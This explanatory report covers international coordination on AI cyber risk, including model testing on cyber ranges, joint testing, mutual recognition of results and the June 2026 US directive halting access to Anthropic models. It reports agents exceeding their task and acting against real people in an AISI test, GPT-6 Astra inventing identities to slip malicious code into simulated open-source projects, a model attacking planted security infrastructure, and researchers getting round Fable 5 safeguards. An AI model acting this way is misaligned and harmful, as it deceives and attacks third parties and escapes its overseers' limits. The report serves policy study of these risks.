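# International coordination on AI cyber risk, and the strain among allies

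## What AI cyber risk is and why it crosses borders

AI cyber risk is the danger that artificial intelligence systems will break into computers and networks, or help people do so. The danger has grown with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, because a system that writes good code can also search other people's code for mistakes. A mistake that lets an intruder in is called a vulnerability, or flaw. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is the software maker's repair. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it. Researchers who find one usually tell the maker privately and delay publication until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

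International coordination on AI cyber risk includes testing new models, giving defenders access to them, fixing security flaws, sharing warnings, agreeing on limits to state hacking, controlling who gets models and chips, and checking that everyone keeps their commitments. Most of the strongest models come from a few American companies, while the networks at risk are all over the world. The governments that would have to cooperate on this work do not always get along.

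A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download it. Other developers keep the file on their own servers and sell use of the model over the internet. Sometimes they offer only restricted access, which limits use to approved users under certain conditions, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little supervision. An agent attacking a network will scan the machines, try credentials, write exploits, read the error messages and continue until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

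### Misuse, overreaching agents and stolen weights

AI cyber risk covers three dangers that call for different remedies. The most familiar is deliberate misuse. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an intrusion that its spokesperson later called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It reportedly disrupted personnel services, including payroll and leave requests, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a security-testing program that directs several AI agents and can plug into large language models (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*). The Commission has offered no attribution, meaning a public finding of who is responsible for an attack. Its spokesperson declined to discuss the matter while the investigation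 was open (Help Net Security, 2026, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit is new. The AI agents they use work fast, search exhaustively and cost little. They are also noisy, so a defender who is watching can spot them, though the NCSC warns that later frameworks may prioritise stealth. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes more generally that AI will probably not change what hostile actors want but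 is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. In August 2026, agents in a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, turned out to have gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It was one of several such incidents across the sector that year, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has also measured this tendency in simulation, using GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September. The security vendor Socket describes the results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of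 499 samples, about 12%. It invented identities and submitted honest contributions to win the developers' trust before trying to slip in malicious code. An explicit ban on internet access cut the figure to 2 of 500.

OpenAI's own test had a better result. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI planted tempting targets in the security infrastructure around a very hard task, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had modelled the test on an incident it had already studied, so Astra's result is reassuring only about that kind of situation. AISI's 12% figure comes from a different situation, with vaguer instructions, and is a high rate for an agent that a customer may run thousands of times.

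Theft of model weights differs from both because the developer loses control of the model. OpenAI protects Astra in layers: it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers over what passes through the system, and looks for abuse afterwards. Only the refusals are part of the weights, and someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The other protections run on the company's servers and would not cover a stolen copy, which the developer could not recall. A thief would have something close to the model that AISI tests with its safeguards switched off, so those tests are a fair guide to what a stolen copy could do.

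### What the models can do

Much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that researchers build for an attacker to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports results on a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Models could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, in each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving at the token limit, so the scores partly depend on the limit AISI chose.

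In May, AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be partly luck. The new checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, which makes this result firmer evidence of progress.

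AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

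In The Last Ones, nobody defended or monitored the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack started from inside. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies under the company's rules if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra took over a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the host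 machine. It also went from ordinary user to full administrator on a hardened operating system. OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own model against it, but this is less of a concern because the rating was unflattering, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation, was somewhat less impressed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found a zero-day in a widely deployed open-source database and turned it into an exploit that ran code on the server. It also broke a common browser's JavaScript engine, though with the content sandbox disabled. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and on tasks that tested evasion Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The two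 accounts can both be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range of targets, but the Critical rating does not mean that Astra can break into any system.

The most recent result, from 1 December, partly answers the complaint that The Last Ones was too easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company that keeps its corporate, management and research networks apart, encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs automated protection on its machines. The agent began with a network connection and no login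 credentials, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator account.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

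AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had no security team or incident response, one important set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September onward. The simulated company also had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Most importantly, a mistake in the router's configuration let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, so the runs don't show whether the same models could have broken in from outside.

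Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems about right. Without safeguards, these models can take over a decently built but unmonitored network for a few hundred dollars. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had an alert security team defending it.

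### Why national action falls short

Most of the work is arguably domestic. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four well-known routes, including phishing, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A government that got its hospitals and power companies to patch quickly and monitor their networks would be much safer, whatever its neighbours did.

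The argument weakens when an attacker can exploit new flaws as well as old ones. Countries run largely the same software. Irregular reproduced the database flaw across several release lines, including the latest, so an exploit for it would have worked in Lagos as well as in London. A government cannot fix such a flaw alone when the people who maintain the code are in another country. It depends on the finder to report the flaw and on the maintainers to fix it.

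Attacks cross borders easily because an intruder can sit in one country, rent a server in a second and hit a target in a third. Investigators in the victim's country then need records that only foreign companies and police can supply. One jurisdiction can also do little about attack tools such as ARTEX. Its developer built it on a Chinese scanning platform, released it in July 2026 and closed the source code after reports of abuse. By then copies, translations and rebranded versions were in circulation, and the research firm Censys counted about 1,500 instances on the internet, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August.

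The developers of the strongest models are mainly in the United States and China. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) finds meaningful offensive capability in models from both countries, though its urgency should be discounted somewhat because the consultancy stands to gain from the increased American cyber spending it recommends. Other countries have little say over how these companies train, guard or release their models. They include the middle powers, states such as Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom that have real diplomatic or technical weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Britain was able to build Zero Energy and learn before most governments what Astra can do to a company network, but it cannot decide how well an American or Chinese developer secures its weights. Waiting is a poor policy, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to seven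 months on AISI's measure.

### Three kinds of collective task

Some tasks that countries need help with require only one willing country, while others require all of them. Economists study this difference in their work on public goods, which are benefits that are hard to withhold from anyone and that one person's use does not diminish. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts combine differently for different public goods. He imagined a low-lying island on which each resident builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land. The flood comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch sets the protection for everyone. He also imagined a ring of missile batteries around a city, where a single hit on the incoming missile saves everybody. The amount of the good that everyone enjoys is the minimum individual contribution in the first case and the maximum in the second. In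 the textbook case, which lies between them, it is the sum of all contributions.

Scott Barrett applied the idea to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country with the right rockets could deflect an asteroid for the whole planet. Limiting climate change depends on all countries' combined emissions. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop transmission, so the date of eradication depended on the last country to do so.

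Testing a model is like the asteroid example. If one competent institute finds out what Astra can do and publishes the result, other governments do not have to repeat the work, and the cost is small compared with the benefit. This can fail if no capable institute gets access to the model, if the institute keeps its findings to itself, or if other governments do not believe it.

Each organisation that installs a patch adds to collective security by removing one target and one machine from which intruders could attack others. No single country's effort determines the overall level of protection. Since part of the benefit goes to outsiders, everyone has some reason to do less than would be best for the group. One competent maintainer can write a patch for all users, but protection then depends on millions of machines installing it, which the NCSC now wants done within hours.

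Guarding model weights is most like maintaining the sea wall, where one breach floods everyone, because a thief needs only one copy. If ten developers hold models of similar strength, and each has an illustrative 3% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all ten avoid theft is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 26%. Making one developer perfectly secure lowers that only to 1 − 0.97^9, or about 24%.

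| Security of the ten developers | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten at 3% | 26% |
| One perfectly secure, nine at 3% | 24% |
| All ten at 1.5% | 14% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 27% |
| Nine perfectly secure, one at 20% | 20% |

Halving every developer's risk reduces the group's risk far more than perfecting one company's defences. In the last two rows, one careless developer undoes most of what the others achieve. With nine developers at 1% and one at 20%, the group's risk is slightly higher than if all ten had stayed at 3%.

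Real thefts would be correlated. If several developers relied on the same faulty software, one break-in method could work against all of them, which makes a theft-free year more likely than the formula implies and a bad year much worse. Thieves also choose their targets. A spy service that finds one company too hard to break into will try another, so the strongest developer's security may protect the group even less than the drop from 26% to 24% suggests. A careful state therefore has a selfish reason to pay for better security in a careless one, much as rich countries free of smallpox had reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. This is harder to arrange when the careless developer belongs to a rival, which may not let foreigners near its servers.

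## Testing models jointly and sharing the results

One government's test of a model can save others from repeating it only if the tester has access to the model and shares the results. In 2026, Britain's institute lost early access to some American models, and its American counterpart stopped publishing.

### How a pre-release cyber test works

The developer usually gives the tester access to the model through the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave the company. The two sides then agree which protections stay on. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests under "deliberately permissive" conditions, with some safety filters off, because testers learn little about whether a model can attack if it refuses to. In separate tests of the safeguards, the tester leaves them on and tries to get round them.

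The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and the model scores by submitting it. A cyber range takes far more work. AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest range, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design, according to Help Net Security. The agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system loaded with hacking tools, and received an objective but no advice on how to reach it. AISI thinks that a bigger budget, a human helper or a better scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) could have improved the results. A test score therefore probably understates what the model could do in skilled hands.

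An agent either gets the flag or doesn't, but the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and have to choose how to score the results. They can report the average success rate, or the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@k. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Pass@k matters more when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the average success rate matters more when a single failure would expose the attacker.

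The developer and the tester's own government normally see more of the results than the public does. The amount published and the timing vary a great deal. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) recounts that AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the British government sent business leaders an open letter two days later.

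Realistic tests can also do damage. The overreaching agents that AISI disclosed in August appeared in a single challenge, which it ran 122 times across several models. AISI found that agents went beyond their task in 10 of those runs, using internet access it had given them because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and staff monitoring runs as they happen. The new limits were necessary, but agents that cannot look things up or download tools will probably score lower, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

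### Who can insist on seeing a model

The British, American and European testers have very different powers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center and the NSA | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements and a June 2026 executive order | The EU's AI Act |
| Can demand a model | No | No | Yes, since August 2026, if the Act covers it |
| Can stop a release | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |

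The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the central role in cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before even a restricted release to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates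 no licensing requirement.

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration had settled the details by 3 August, but an official would not immediately say which measures it would use or how it would report results. The framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose whether a review had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

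Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models on published ones. That risk is a weaker reason to hide the threshold, which the government could describe in words, as OpenAI does with its Critical rating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. That would provide a real check on the NSA but do little to reassure foreign governments, because these centres work for the Pentagon.

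CAISSI might have been the more open partner, but it is in poor shape. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The White House had also asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Some observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the center influence and money,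 but those ties would also make it harder for foreign governments to tell the center's technical judgements from political ones.

The EU has the strongest law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with its AI Office doing the technical work. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Farrell points out that the Act requires no approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

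The law also applies only where there is a link to the European market, though EU guidelines treat some internal uses of a model as putting it on the market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, argued in April that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos because Anthropic had not released it there, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies that month. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office has more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire specialists on EU pay scales, while AISI can pay above standard rates and had over 100 technical staff.

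Britain benefited from skill and good relations until September. That month, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

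In October, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A European Commission demand for access would be harder to refuse than a British request. But a developer facing conflicting demands from Brussels and the White House could launch later in Europe, so the Commission's powers don't remove Europe's dependence on Washington either.

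### What the joint exercises found

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

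The third joint exercise dealt with agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Nine members took part. The paper does not list the United States among the participants, though the testers used an American implementation of one of the benchmarks. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on hacking.

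AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones from InterCode. All three began from the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each then changed different settings to see how they affected the scores. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

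In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and Model F solved 56.5%. On Cybench, they solved only 10.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than anything else the testers varied, so two institutes that each report a "cyber score" may be measuring quite different abilities.

Testers can get different scores from the same model even on identical tasks. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more approaches to the InterCode tasks, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's results barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. An institute that tested both models at a high temperature would understate Model E's lead.

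The summary in AISI's *International joint testing exercise* identifies Model F as the model whose performance suffered, but the full report's statistical analysis and temperature tests both point to Model E. The summary probably has the labels swapped, which could mislead a ministry that read only that part.

Faults in the test environment can also lower a score. The instructions for one InterCode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed every attempt. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults do not explain all of the failures. Still, an institute that fixed its test environment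 would probably report higher scores for the same model than one that did not.

Some settings mattered less than the testers expected. When they removed the Python tool, the agents usually ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but that result is no longer a good guide to frontier models, since Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Seah and colleagues offer sounder advice, which is to find where extra tokens stop helping a comparable model and set the limit beyond that point.

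In the fraud and leakage half of the exercise, two AI models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the AI judges were too lenient. Governments will need this kind of judgement for cases like Astra's attacks on simulated open-source projects, where checking for a captured flag can't show whether the agent overstepped.

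The Network ran these exercises to refine its testing methods, and the cyber tests used only models that anyone could download. The nine participants did not jointly test a dangerous model before its release, which would have required the developer's consent. The Network has since focused even more on method. It took its present name, with "measurement" in place of "safety", and completed its first best-practice guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Measurement is a sensible focus for governments that disagree about regulation, since they can agree on how to count successes while postponing the harder question of how many are too many.

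### How states accept each other's security certificates

Governments have faced a similar problem with ordinary security products such as firewalls, whose makers don't want every country they sell in to repeat the same inspection. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 1998 and now has roughly thirty members, governments accept certificates issued by other members. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against an international standard, the Common Criteria, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

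Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body at work. Members also reassess one another periodically. The arrangement is not a binding treaty, and each government can still apply its own rules to systems that handle national secrets.

The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. Until 2014, members automatically accepted certificates up to level 4, but a revision that year lowered the general limit to level 2. Members would still accept more demanding evaluations if they followed a collaborative protection profile. This is a document in which governments, laboratories and manufacturers agree on the security requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall, and on how to test them.

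They narrowed the rule because two certificates at level 4 were not necessarily comparable. Manufacturers had wide freedom to define what the evaluators would examine, and evaluators at that level used a good deal of judgement. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and a product could be out of date by the time its certificate arrived. A shared profile left less to judgement and made it easier for another laboratory to repeat the work. But many products had no profile, and automatic acceptance became more limited for them. A smaller group of European states continued to accept higher-level certificates from one another under a separate agreement.

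### What mutual recognition of AI tests would need

Most AI tests today resemble the old level 4 certificates, in that skilled people use their judgement on their own tasks. Recognition would have to start with common tasks and settings. The Network's exercises have helped with the settings, but Cybench and InterCode are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not. Institutes would need to share a private pool of tasks and replace them regularly. That would be hard, because a range like Zero Energy takes months to build.

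Agreeing on the score that should trigger a warning is partly a statistical problem. Suppose governments want a warning whenever a model completes a range in at least half of its attempts, and the model's true success rate is 60%. An institute that runs ten attempts has about a 17% chance of seeing the model succeed in fewer than half. Two institutes that each run ten attempts independently will therefore get opposite results roughly 28% of the time, even with identical tasks and settings. With 50 attempts each, that falls to about 11%. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $429, so 50 attempts would cost roughly $21,000, which any of these governments could afford.

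Politics is the greater obstacle to a common threshold. The American threshold is classified, so if the NSA rated a model as covered, a European official would not know what criteria the model had met. The EU's AI Act applies a broad legal test of "systemic risk", and Britain has no statutory threshold.

The detailed results also need a secure channel, because a full test report may describe unpatched flaws or a working method of attack. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They will also hold regular exchanges on capabilities and methods, and work on compatible standards so that each can recognise sound security practices.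 But they have promised only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and recognising a company's security practices is easier than accepting another country's assessment of a model. Five Eyes channels also leave out France, Japan and most of the Network.

Every tester has some problem with independence. CAISSI is moving closer to a White House that is determined to lead in AI. AISI needs the goodwill of the companies it judges, which gives it a reason to be lenient, although its reports on Astra suggest that it has not been. Common Criteria laboratories have a similar incentive because manufacturers pay them. Members of that arrangement address this by inspecting one another's certification bodies, and AI institutes could do the same. If Canadian staff sat in on a British test and saw the raw logs, Ottawa would have better grounds for accepting the result than if it saw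 only a published summary. The staff exchanges that Britain and Canada are considering could develop into this kind of inspection.

The 2014 revision suggests starting with narrow findings. A certificate that a model is "safe" would cover too many different judgements for other governments to accept it easily. They could more easily accept a statement that a named version, with its safeguards off and a stated budget, completed an agreed task in a given number of attempts. Such a statement would also need to expire soon. About a month after AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, a later version of the same model solved an industrial range that no model had finished before.

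## Deciding which allies may use the strongest cyber models

A government gets limited help from knowing what a model can do if its own defenders cannot use it. In 2026, American companies, and increasingly the American government, decided which foreign banks, software makers and cyber agencies could use the strongest models to search their own systems. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly ordered one company to cut off all foreign users of two of these models, including users in allied countries.

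### How restricted access works

Under restricted access, the model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can see who is using the model, limit what it will answer, and close accounts.

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criteria for the group it added on 2 June. It looked for organisations whose code so many others rely on that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it required each to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria suit a large software supplier better than a national cyber agency, which may protect thousands of networks but maintains little code that others run.

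Members could look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, probe finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage test break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also keeps records to spot abuse. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the version on offer in November, gives 30 days as the default period for keeping customers' data. By default, a foreign agency looking for weak points in its own government's networks would therefore leave a record of its search with an American company for a month. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that monitors records held on the customer's own systems.

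Getting permission to use the models is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after Glasswing members had used up their free credits, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. Applying for permission has also become somewhat easier. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is absorbing Glasswing's members.

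Anthropic can withdraw access from a user it no longer trusts. The American government can stop the service through export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. The French government could forbid a French hospital to use the model but could not keep the service running. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the developers' choices also affect competition between security companies, whose advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure.

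### Who got access between April and June

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, all American, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic did not name them. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

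Starting with these companies made sense because a repair to Windows or to the iPhone's software protects everyone who installs it, in any country. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But governments and companies also run a lot of software commissioned for their own use, such as a Portuguese tax office's payment system, and the partners in California were not going to search it.

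In April, AISI was testing Mythos Preview while most European agencies had no access to it. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Berlin non-profit KIRA, complained that month that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models. Britain's advantage was limited. AISI had the model to measure its dangers, and this did not entitle British hospitals or power companies to use it on their own networks.

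Three Japanese banks received Mythos in May after the American Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor. The timing suggests but does not prove that good relations with Washington helped. Anthropic had meanwhile refused to give EU regulators access. OpenAI said it would give the EU its latest model, and the French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks. OpenAI's offer made Europe less dependent on Anthropic, but because OpenAI is also American, it did not reduce Europe's dependence on Washington.

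The expansion of 2 June added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. In early June the EU also negotiated access to the forthcoming Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. It switched both models off three days later.

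### The June directive

The Commerce Department did not publish its directive, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which received it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security without giving details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

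The mention of foreigners inside the country reflects an old rule in American export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm adds that such an order is hard to obey because many requests reach a model through a customer's sales software, coding tools or AI agents, and the developer may not know the nationality of the person behind them.

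Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Techzine, some Glasswing members reportedly kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not explicitly mention.

Anthropic later explained that the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed how much this mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do everything the researchers had shown.

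Security professionals objected within days. More than 100 signed an open letter, according to SC Media, and the count later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories, from the United States and allied countries, asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks, DIGIT reports.

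Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded on 14 June while visiting Ireland, the day before G7 leaders gathered at Evian in France. He blamed nobody for the situation but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", and urged countries to build and diversify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

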